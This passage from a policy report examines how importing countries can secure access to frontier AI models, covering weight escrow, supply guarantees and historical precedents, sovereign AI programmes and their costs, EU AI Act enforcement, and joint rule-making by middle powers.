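With a local copy, an importer would not need to collect anything. Software buyers sometimes use escrow, in which a third party holds a program's source code and releases it if the supplier fails. An importer could ask for the same arrangement for a model's weights. Leicht notes that developers fear theft from poorly secured foreign data centres, so the importer would have to invest in security first. It would also need enough processors to run the model. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked processors for Kimi K3, its large open-weight model, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

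The US government would almost certainly refuse to let a foreign escrow agent release a model that it had just judged too dangerous for foreigners. It might accept escrow for the previous generation of models, whose dangers officials understand better and which rivals have often matched. An older model would let a hospital keep using AI to write discharge letters, but it would be less useful to a cyber agency that needs to find flaws before attackers do.

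### Why promises of supply are fragile

A well-drafted guarantee may still fail if the producing government gains more by breaking it than by keeping it. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* how that temptation arises. Global networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other nodes. A state can use a hub to monitor what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders.

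Farrell and Newman compare the internet with the financial messaging network that banks use to tell each other about transfers. The United States and its allies together could both monitor the messaging network and exclude others from it. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they cut other countries off.

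Until June 2026, hosted AI looked more like the internet. American developers served most of the world, and officials had no established way to stop them. The order to Anthropic changed that, even if its legal basis was weak. The US government is also freer to act alone in AI than it was in finance. SWIFT, the main financial messaging network, is a Belgian company, so the EU had a part in excluding Iranian banks in 2012, whereas no ally had to agree before Fable became unavailable.

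The panopticon effect also matters for access guarantees. A ministry that uses a hosted model sends its requests to a foreign company, whose government may be able to demand them. Running a copy of the model on its own computers protects the ministry from both surveillance and a cut-off.

A government can benefit from a chokepoint without closing it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept in terms of gaining "a bargaining advantage". The United States could leave a country's access to frontier models untouched but bring it up during a tariff dispute. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) already describes these models as "new instruments of American influence". An access guarantee that covers only security restrictions would not address such pressure, so an importer should also ask the United States to promise not to use access as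 leverage in unrelated disputes.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye held an older, more optimistic view. As Farrell and Newman summarise it, networks usually create mutual dependence, and one-sided advantages shrink with time. By 2025 Farrell, in *The Weaponized World Economy*, accepted that other powers could now use their own chokepoints against the United States. The bargaining strategy can work only if this is true of middle powers and not just China. The ASML interviews suggest that the dependence does run both ways, but very unevenly.

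### What earlier promises were worth

The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. It did not cut off its European allies, but Europe still built its own system, Galileo. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that assurances of access "are never fully credible", even between friends. They expect the problem to be worse in AI because the models belong to private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors.

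Two later events complicate that conclusion. The United States had opposed Galileo, but in 2004, once Europe was clearly going ahead with it, it signed an agreement with the EU to make the two systems compatible. In 2007 it announced that the next generation of GPS satellites would not have the equipment for degrading the civilian signal worldwide, which was more convincing than a promise not to degrade it. An ally that held a model's weights would have a similar assurance, because the producing government could no longer switch that copy off. Galileo took well over a decade to go from approval to its first services, and Europe relied on GPS in the meantime.

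For most of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. The controls had largely collapsed by 2000, because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and American industry objected to losing sales. Foreign governments did not need to negotiate a guarantee of supply. But a hosted model is much harder to copy than a published algorithm, so the precedent fits open-weight models far better than hosted ones. The controls also took most of a decade to fail, and a country locked out of frontier AI for that long would already have suffered the damage.

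During those years American companies often sold foreigners a deliberately weaker product. Netscape's international web browser used 40-bit encryption keys while its American one used 128-bit keys, and a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in 1995 with about a week of computing. An access guarantee should specify the version that comparable American customers get, because a guarantee of only "a frontier model" would let companies supply a weaker one.

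Woodward and Rogoyski cite security of supply in defence as a model for the assurances they propose. The Pentagon has Security of Supply Arrangements with more than a dozen partners, including Australia, Britain, India and Japan. These are not legally binding, but they let a partner ask the Pentagon for a priority rating under the Defense Production Act. A rating would oblige the American manufacturer to put the partner's order ahead of commercial ones.

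Something similar could help with AI when computing power is short, since an allied cyber agency could ask for priority access. It would not help against an export ban, because the government that grants the priority would be the one imposing the ban. Some countries have made binding commitments on other goods, though. In 2000, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden signed a treaty that includes commitments on supplying each other with defence goods. Each of them makes parts that the others need, which is rarely true of a country that buys frontier AI.

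### Foreign revenue as a restraint

Producing countries have good reasons to keep selling. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* describes how wide access to American technology let companies earn abroad, reinvest at home and set technical standards that other governments had to accommodate. Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), a strategy paper Leicht co-wrote, urges the US government to sign up allied customers before China can offer them a credible alternative.

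Customers can switch to other suppliers, at least for some tasks. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models. Its users can change models more easily than a hospital or a bank can, but their choices show where business may go if American access becomes unreliable. Woodward and Rogoyski expect each act of coercion to speed up the search for other suppliers.

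None of this prevented the order in June. The people who decide on export controls are not responsible for a developer's sales, and a government that fears a cyberattack may consider a few weeks of lost revenue acceptable. Much of Anthropic's revenue was also not at risk, because its older models stayed on sale. A permanent ban on all foreign customers would cost developers far more, and they would fight it.

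AI developers' foreign revenue protects importing countries best against a long, general cut-off, and much less against a short one, a delayed release, or the exclusion of a single small country. Losing every customer in Portugal would barely reduce an American developer's revenue, and if computing power were scarce, the developer could soon sell the capacity to someone else. The Stanford memo adds that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust, assurances matter less than mutual leverage. Portugal would be better protected by an EU agreement under which cutting off one member put the developer's sales in all 27 member states at risk.

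## The case for domestic and fallback capability

An access guarantee protects a country only if the supplier honours it. Supporters of "sovereign AI" want the country to have its own AI to use if the supplier does not. At a minimum, this means fallback capability, which consists of models and computers that the country controls and can switch to when foreign access ends. The most ambitious version is a national model that rivals the best American ones.

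### From national models to selected layers

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told a conference in Paris in November 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey of what companies sell as sovereign AI, quotes the remark. Huang has a commercial interest in this view because Nvidia sells AI chips, but some governments agree with him. South Korea chose five teams to build national models and gave them money and computing power. In a technical report quoted by CNAS, the team led by SK Telecom says its model is meant to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models".

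South Korea wants its own AI models partly for cultural reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicts the South Korean government's position. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the country's interest in its own models to that answer.

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) identifies four motives for seeking AI sovereignty: keeping critical systems secure and running, capturing economic value, fitting models to local language and law, and gaining weight in international rule-making. A government needs to know which of these it is paying for. Adapting a foreign model to Icelandic may solve a language problem, but it won't protect a hospital from losing the service if the model runs on rented American servers.

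The word "sovereign" is used broadly. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) even counts alignment as a sovereign AI strategy, on the grounds that it can increase a country's control over the technology it uses. Tanner and colleagues also rule out full self-sufficiency for almost every country and recommend "managed interdependence" instead.

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which a country keeps alternatives at the layers that matter most to it and accepts dependence at the others, so that losing one supplier doesn't force a political concession. Its main example is Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. Japan would own the models and the industrial data behind them. But Noetra plans to train on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so the US government could still restrict its hardware.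 Brookings suggests reducing that exposure with stockpiles of processors, Japanese and Korean chips for inference, and open-weight models in reserve.

### Why the frontier is out of reach

The cost of training a frontier model grows about 3.5-fold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Each year, developers use five times as much computing power as the year before, while a dollar spent on chips buys only about 1.5 times as much performance. Dividing the first rate by the second gives roughly the same increase in cost.

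Suppose a government approves $300 million in 2026, roughly enough for one frontier training programme that year. Its laboratory then needs three years to build the computers, hire researchers and train the model. If costs grow 3.5-fold each year, a frontier programme in 2029 would cost about 43 times as much, or nearly $13 billion. The government would then have to find even more for the next model.

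The trend may not last, because power, capital and training data are becoming harder to get. An earlier Epoch AI study found that costs had grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost in 2029 would still be about $4 billion.

These figures cover only the final training run. Developers also pay for failed experiments and for researchers, who Woodward and Rogoyski estimate account for a quarter to a half of development costs. A government can raise the money faster than it can acquire the experience of a laboratory that has already trained several generations of models. It also takes time to build the computers. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and the largest known site already has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

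However, matching an older model keeps getting cheaper. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026. Many governments could therefore afford to train a model a few years behind the frontier, if they had a use for one. It would have to compete with free open-weight models, which are also behind the frontier. A later section covers how much users lose by using such models.

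### What a country can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with little existing capability should give up on training frontier models and spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on four other things. The costs are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Capability | What the country gets | Indicative cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference | Computers at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier ends access |
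| Control of data | Legal authority over data, and the power to audit systems in use | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreigners see sensitive data |
| Adapted national models | Open-weight models with further training on local languages and subjects | Under $10 million per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Staff who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The country cannot judge what it is buying |

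The costs of actual projects roughly match the figure for adapted models. Taiwan spent $7.4 million on TAIDE, a family of models based on Meta's open-weight Llama, according to Lawfare. The cost of inference depends on how many people need it. The University of Cape Town is setting up a shared computing facility for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million, but the facility aims to serve only about 300 users by its third year.

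A country that spent $150 million on domestic inference, $15 million on three adapted models and $30 million a year on evaluation would pay $315 million over five years, not counting replacement chips. That is about the price of the single training programme in the earlier example, and it would leave the country with useful capability.

Domestic inference matters most if foreign access ends. To be ready for that, a country needs stored weights, processors, and prior testing of the model on the work it would have to take over. Processors left idle until an emergency lose value, and nobody learns to operate them. It makes more sense to use them every day for confidential work, such as tax records, and to decide beforehand which less urgent jobs would give way to hospitals and cyber defence after a cut-off. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports an experiment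 in which AI public services ran effectively on local computers with modest resources.

Cyber defence is harder to cover with a fallback model. Woodward and Rogoyski think a model behind the frontier can sort security alerts, review code and help decide which flaws to repair first. But attackers may have a better model, so Woodward and Rogoyski treat a fallback as minimum protection and think defenders still need frontier access.

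### What national programmes have delivered

Governments' sovereign AI projects have so far mostly been for infrastructure such as data centres, which accounted for 59 per cent of the 184 projects in the CNAS index in June 2026. Another 32 per cent were for models and 9 per cent for data. More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have an American partner. Nvidia supplies processors to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

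The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between the April and August editions of the index. Countries may be becoming more self-reliant, but some of these projects may have foreign partners they have not disclosed. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

About 40 per cent of the model projects train from scratch, and CNAS judges that all of these models lag far behind the frontier. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the larger ones, has 519 billion parameters, uses 33 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the active parameters times the tokens, which gives about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the 10^26 threshold that Schwab and colleagues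 used to identify countries with a frontier developer.

A domestic model can be worth having even if it is smaller than frontier models. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. The adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. The canton needed a good translator that it could run under its own control, and a frontier model would have added little.

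Canada is backing a company instead. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government announced an investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto developer. Projections put the cost of a single frontier model in late 2027 at one to three billion dollars, so this money will not make Cohere a frontier developer, but it may keep a Canadian supplier in business for companies and ministries that want one.

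**Britain.** The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for public AI computing power to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. Britain had also hoped for private capacity from Stargate UK, but OpenAI shelved that project in 2026, and the government had no vote in that decision. The government's Sovereign AI unit works like a venture capital firm (Liu, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, 2026). It has invested in the defence company Agon and in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company founded by Google's parent, Alphabet (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, 2026).

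Britain has also started buying research from domestic companies, which keep their intellectual property. The first two awards total £5.1 million, less than 3 per cent of the scheme's budget (Wraight, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, 2026). Arondite gets £3.1 million for military AI, and Doubleword gets £2 million to make models cheaper to run on British infrastructure (EconoTimes, *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million*, 2026). Doubleword's work would directly help a fallback, because more efficient inference lets the same processors serve more hospitals.

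In February 2025 the EU announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres. In July 2026 it opened a tender that offers up to €10 billion in public money for up to seven sites, and it is seeking at least €20 billion more from private investors. Brookings points out that the public commitment shrank over those 18 months. The first sites should open around mid-2028. If each site holds about 100,000 processors, as the EU originally planned, seven would have about 700,000 in total, compared with the roughly 550,000 already at Colossus 2, a single site in Tennessee.

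Seven gigafactories would still be a very large fallback if Europe reserves some of their capacity for that purpose. They also need customers, and the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, would have public bodies consider criteria other than price when they buy cloud and AI services. Brookings calls the Act a small step and doubts that the current draft will change many purchases.

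**India.** The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about $1.2 billion for processors, models, data and safety work. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), by two Accenture researchers writing in a personal capacity, found that India had ordered thousands of processors but did not regularly publish how much researchers used them or what an hour of use cost. India was also collecting language data without linking it closely to the new processors. At the time it had no fully home-grown foundation model. It presented two national models, Sarvam and Param2, at its AI summit in February 2026, and by mid-2026 it had 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country.

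India's models are for Indian languages and services such as health and education, where foreign developers have less reason to perform well. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) uses India and the UAE as evidence that a country without complete sovereignty need not depend on the United States or China.

### Sovereignty as a product

American companies have turned the demand for independence into a large business. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. The company sells "AI factories", complete data centres that it can sometimes install within 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries. National telephone companies often run them.

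Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell several kinds of "sovereign" cloud, which differ mainly in who operates the computers. OpenAI offers countries local data storage, customised versions of ChatGPT and sometimes a data centre, but keeps ownership of the models. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 of these OpenAI partnerships in June 2026.

| Package | Who runs it | What the buyer gains | What an American order could still stop |
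|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud with extra controls | The American company | Data stays in the country, and the buyer may hold the encryption keys | The whole service |
| Partner-run cloud | A local company using American software | More protection from foreign demands for data | Updates, support and new chips |
| Disconnected cloud | Approved local staff | The system can run without the vendor's network | Updates and replacement parts |
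| Nvidia AI factory | Often a national telephone company | Computers under local control | New chips and support |
| OpenAI's country programme | OpenAI, sometimes in a local data centre | Local storage and a customised service | The model |

Many of these packages protect data better than they protect supply. France's S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud technology under French management. This arrangement should make it harder for American authorities to use the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data that American companies hold abroad, but it doesn't oblige Google to keep supplying new software. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that this promise implies such an order could apply to them.

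The study, published by Stanford HAI, concludes that these packages "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. A ministry that replaces a rented cloud with an Nvidia AI factory no longer needs the cloud company but needs Nvidia more, because moving its software to another maker's chips would mean rewriting much of it. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which makes its criticism of their products more persuasive.

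Yew and colleagues compare the packages with the concessions that Western oil companies held in the Middle East in the twentieth century. The host government was sovereign in name, but a foreign company had exclusive rights over its land and controlled production. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since AI companies come to sell a resource rather than buy one. Some also receive something valuable, however, as when Iceland gave OpenAI language data in return for access. Yew and colleagues recommend recording where such data goes and measuring how much technology the buyer receives, which would help a government tell whether it is learning to run the system or only renting it.

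Moving dependence to another layer can still be a gain. Processors that a country can operate without the vendor will work for years after the last delivery, which gives the country time to negotiate, buy elsewhere or adapt. Before paying for a system, the buyer should disconnect it for a week to check that it runs without the vendor.

### A formula for how much to own

Singh and Sengupta try to put the trade-off between control and openness into mathematics. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), computing power (C), models (M) and norms (N), which covers local languages and values. The sovereignty index is a weighted average:

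S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

Each score rises quickly with the first money spent and more slowly afterwards. The model score also gets a bonus proportional to the product of the data and computing scores (D × C), because data is of little use without the computing power to train a model on it. A country with 0.8 for data and 0.1 for computing has a product of 0.08, while one with 0.45 for each has about 0.20. They therefore advise India to pay for data and processors together.

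The planner then chooses how open to be. Openness (O) runs from 0, for a country that uses nothing foreign, to 1, for one that is fully connected. The country's welfare is:

W = α·S + (1 − α)·g·ln(1 + kO) − λ·p·O

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty. The numbers g and k set how large the benefits of openness are and how fast they level off, p is the cost of exposure to foreign suppliers, and λ is how much the government minds that cost. Welfare is highest where a little more openness adds as much benefit as risk:

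O* = (1 − α)·g / (λ·p) − 1/k

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

With invented values of α = 0.7, g = 1, k = 4, λ = 1 and p = 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.3/0.5 − 0.25 = 0.35. If the country builds a fallback that halves the damage from a cut-off, p falls to 0.25 and the best level rises to 0.95. A country with a good fallback can safely import more, which is perhaps the best argument for having one.

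The formula leaves this link out. Spending raises S but doesn't affect p, so anyone using the model has to adjust p by hand. The answer is also very sensitive to values nobody has measured. If a frightening episode such as the June order doubled λ in the original example, the best level of openness would fall from 0.35 to 0.05.

Singh and Sengupta also propose a minimum return for Indian projects. They take old estimates that raising one rupee of public money costs the economy 1.54 to 2.17 rupees, and divide by α = 0.7 to get a threshold of 2.2 to 3.1. But a point on a sovereignty index has no obvious value in rupees, so a minister could not apply the threshold to a budget. Their underlying advice, to stop expanding projects whose processors sit idle or whose data nobody uses, is sound.

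### Adopting first

Critics think the whole effort distracts governments from using AI well. Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat and co-founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI, argues in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* (2026) that national champions solve the wrong problem, because today's best model is ordinary within months. He writes that sovereignty "is about optionality, not ownership", and thinks a country should be able to test many models and switch between them so that no single supplier can coerce it.

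NYU DRI's *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* reports a similar worry that Europe might lose a decade rebuilding cloud services and models instead of using existing tools to strengthen its manufacturing. The Tony Blair Institute likewise expects countries to fall behind mainly by failing to use available AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of its view, the institute accepts that essential services need some domestic computing power.

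June's events partly support Ito, since a customer who could switch quickly from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google lost little. But all three companies are American, so a wider order could cover them all and leave only Chinese models or a domestic fallback.

Brookings replies that after years of fast adoption, data builds up in the supplier's system, employees learn its tools, and ministers become reluctant to disturb services that citizens use every day. A country that adopted quickly to have more choice could end up with less. Switching is likely to be hardest in factories and power grids, where a faulty replacement can stop production or cut off electricity.

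At the budgets Woodward and Rogoyski describe, a country can do both. The two aims conflict when a government puts billions into a national model that few people want, or makes its offices use a weaker domestic product for work that isn't sensitive. A ministry that adopts a foreign model this year can keep its data in a portable format and test a second model on the same tasks. This is much cheaper at the start than after ten years with one supplier.

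## The case for rules made by importing countries together

An importing country can set rules for how a foreign company sells an AI model there and how local banks, hospitals and courts use it, though it cannot decide how the company trains the model. Supporters of market rules want importing countries to use this power, jointly where possible. A developer might leave Chile rather than redesign a product for it, but would be more reluctant to leave twenty countries that made the same demand. Market rules mainly aim to make AI safe and hold its suppliers accountable, whereas alignment, bargaining and domestic capability mainly aim to keep it available.

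### What the EU requires of foreign developers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places greater demands on foreign developers than any other importer's law. The law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act covers every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Such a model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Most developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

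The developer of every such model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this class, though its developer can argue otherwise. This threshold is a tenth of the one Schwab and colleagues use to identify frontier developers, so the class can include models well behind the frontier. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons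 and loss of human control. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and most of the developers concerned have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

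Quartz (2026) reports that the office can also restrict a model's access to the European market. That would hurt the developer most, but European hospitals would lose the model too, much as they lost Fable in June. The Act does not prevent a developer from choosing to withdraw a model.

The EU AI Office may also be too small for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

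### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI that were due to start that August. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring will now start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices in August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up their authorities. The amendment did not delay the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

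The amendment also gave the AI Office more control over finished products. The office alone now supervises AI systems made by the same corporate group as the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the service and the model. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. In both cases, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and impose daily penalties if it refuses to cooperate.

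This is a mixed result for a small member state such as Malta, which can no longer investigate ChatGPT on its own but would have struggled to do so anyway. The AI Office decides whether to act, but Malta can now send it a reasoned request, and the office must reply within four months, giving its reasons if it declines.

The Commission also lost its power to give codes of practice general force across the EU. According to the preamble, the codes have "limited legal effect" and create no legal presumption that a developer has complied, though a developer can still point to the code as evidence.

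### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Other importing countries have written a great deal about general-purpose AI, but little of it is binding. This finding comes from an August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the EU and 19 countries and territories without a frontier developer. The researchers chose jurisdictions from nine regions, partly by which languages they could read. To check that the sample covered a wide range, they scored each jurisdiction on factors such as economic weight, defence, computing power and diplomacy. Scores ran from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. The sample is not random, so its percentages don't describe importing countries in general.

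In June and July 2026 the team searched official texts and found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that dealt with general-purpose AI. They divided these into separate provisions and recorded whom each one addressed, how forceful it was and the consequences of breaching it. They also recorded where a full search had found nothing. They left out defence, court rulings and voluntary commitments by industry.

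| Area | What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A duty to assess risks of serious, widespread harm | Only the EU and South Korea impose a binding, economy-wide duty on developers |
| Evaluation | A duty to test a model or system, or to check claims about it | 136 provisions, of which six are in binding law |
| Prohibitions | Bans, and ways of detecting a breach | 127 bans; 56 per cent do not mention detection |
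| Incident reporting | A duty to report serious harm after it happens | 27 provisions; only the EU binds developers |

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea eight. Half of the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, including Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Kenya, as well as France and Germany, where the EU's rules apply directly.

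Even the binding rules rarely apply to the company that trained the model. Britain's 12 are in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on a model's developer. Brazil's cover election material, criminal offences and the courts' own use of AI. A Brazilian court has to report an AI incident within 72 hours, but only to another part of the state. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills that would place demanding duties on developers, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

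Outside the EU, South Korea has gone furthest. Its 2025 framework act and the decree under it require developers to assess and manage the risks of a model if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, is state of the art and could have a severe impact. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but falls below the Korean threshold. The study is inconsistent on whether Korean law also obliges developers to have their models evaluated. According to its abstract, only the EU does so, but a later chapter also lists a Korean provision. The largest fine under the Korean act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

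The figures understate the pressure on the companies that use AI. Bank supervisors in the UAE have issued guidance that is not legally binding, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Such guidance works because the regulator already has power over the company. A financial supervisor has no such power over a developer in San Francisco, and its reporting rules may not apply to an AI failure that involves no fraud, data leak or outage.

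Countries negotiating a treaty against the most dangerous AI capabilities would have little existing law to build on. Of the 127 bans, 90 prohibit a particular use of AI and only 24 prohibit a capability. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The count excludes defence law, where some such bans may exist, and its categories are based partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps make the EU's law look the most complete.

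### Acting as a group

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, made the best-known appeal for joint action at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He argued that countries that negotiate alone with a dominant power compete to be the most accommodating, and that middle powers should act together. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies). He proposed different coalitions for different problems instead of a single bloc. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* similarly suggests that countries such as India, Indonesia and Nigeria might work with Europe on regulation while dealing with American and Asian companies on industrial uses.

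The most ambitious proposal is for countries to pool the chokepoints they control. *The Future's Not Set*, by the blogger guywj, summarises a plan that Judith Dada published in the Economist after Fable was withdrawn. Countries would combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise, and use them to bargain for access to American models. Each asset is fragile alone, but together they would be harder to replace. The plan's main weakness is that the US government could offer members better deals one at a time.

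Brookings proposes that middle powers buy AI from each other under binding, reciprocal commitments. Germany might agree to buy a Japanese system for its railways, and Japan a European one for its hospitals. Suppliers would get data from real use and guaranteed customers, which would make it easier for them to borrow. Brookings would limit the purchases to critical and regulated systems such as power grids and ports. It estimates that a credible programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that European and national funds can plausibly supply only tens of billions.

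Countries could also jointly buy existing models. If ten health ministries each spent €4 million a year on a hosted model, a joint contract would be worth €40 million, which is still small for a frontier developer but large enough to get negotiated terms instead of the standard ones. The EU bought its Covid-19 vaccines this way, and when AstraZeneca fell behind on deliveries in 2021, the European Commission took it to court in Brussels. The judge ordered the company to deliver 50 million more doses over the summer or pay €10 for each missing one, although the EU had asked for far more. AstraZeneca was free to supply those doses, whereas an American export order could forbid a developer to supply its model. Joint buyers would therefore gain better prices, notice and refunds, but they would be no safer from a cut-off.

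Governments that prefer to buy separately could still agree on what they require of suppliers. Japan's 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI requires checks before a system is used and after any major update to the model. If Canada, India and Brazil asked for the same evidence, a developer could prepare it once, and each government would find it easier to insist on it. Schwab and colleagues report that Leicht distinguishes such neutral requirements from rules that favour domestic suppliers, which he considers a first step towards protectionism. Their study found no rules favouring domestic suppliers in its sample.

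Brookings expects the US government to resist any coalition that tries to build its own alternatives. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on chips or use its security alliances to discourage members. In August 2026, Reuters reported one sign of this resistance, a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the American-led AI statement. According to the draft, a country cannot sign the Pax Silica Declaration and also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was WAICO, China's rival organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and its wording could also cover a project involving only middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

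**Shared testing.** Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the study have a public body that evaluates AI models, and sharing the work would avoid a lot of duplication. Kenya could test how a model answers medical questions in Swahili while Japan tested how it controls factory robots. An international network of these bodies already exists, and Kenya belongs to it. But only the EU's AI Office can force a developer to act on a test result. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal under which other countries would record serious incidents in the same categories as the EU and report them to the office, which can order a model off the European market. Kenya would then benefit from the EU's powers, but would probably have to follow its methods and priorities.

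*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) sees a larger role for testers. Modern AI is so opaque that outsiders have to rely on audits and certificates, which gives influence to whoever controls them. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI, so a technically able third country could verify them for both. Singapore or Switzerland might suit this role. But an auditor can't test a model without access to it. Britain has perhaps the most experienced testing institute of any importing country, yet the White House interrupted the institute's early access to new American models in September 2026.

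### Trade agreements that limit digital rules

Some importing countries have already agreed not to adopt certain rules. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each of them from demanding a company's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of selling its software. A regulator may still ask for them in a specific investigation. Mexico could therefore examine a model's code after an accident, but a law requiring every foreign developer to hand over its code before launch would probably break the agreement. It is less clear whether a model's weights count as source code or an algorithm.

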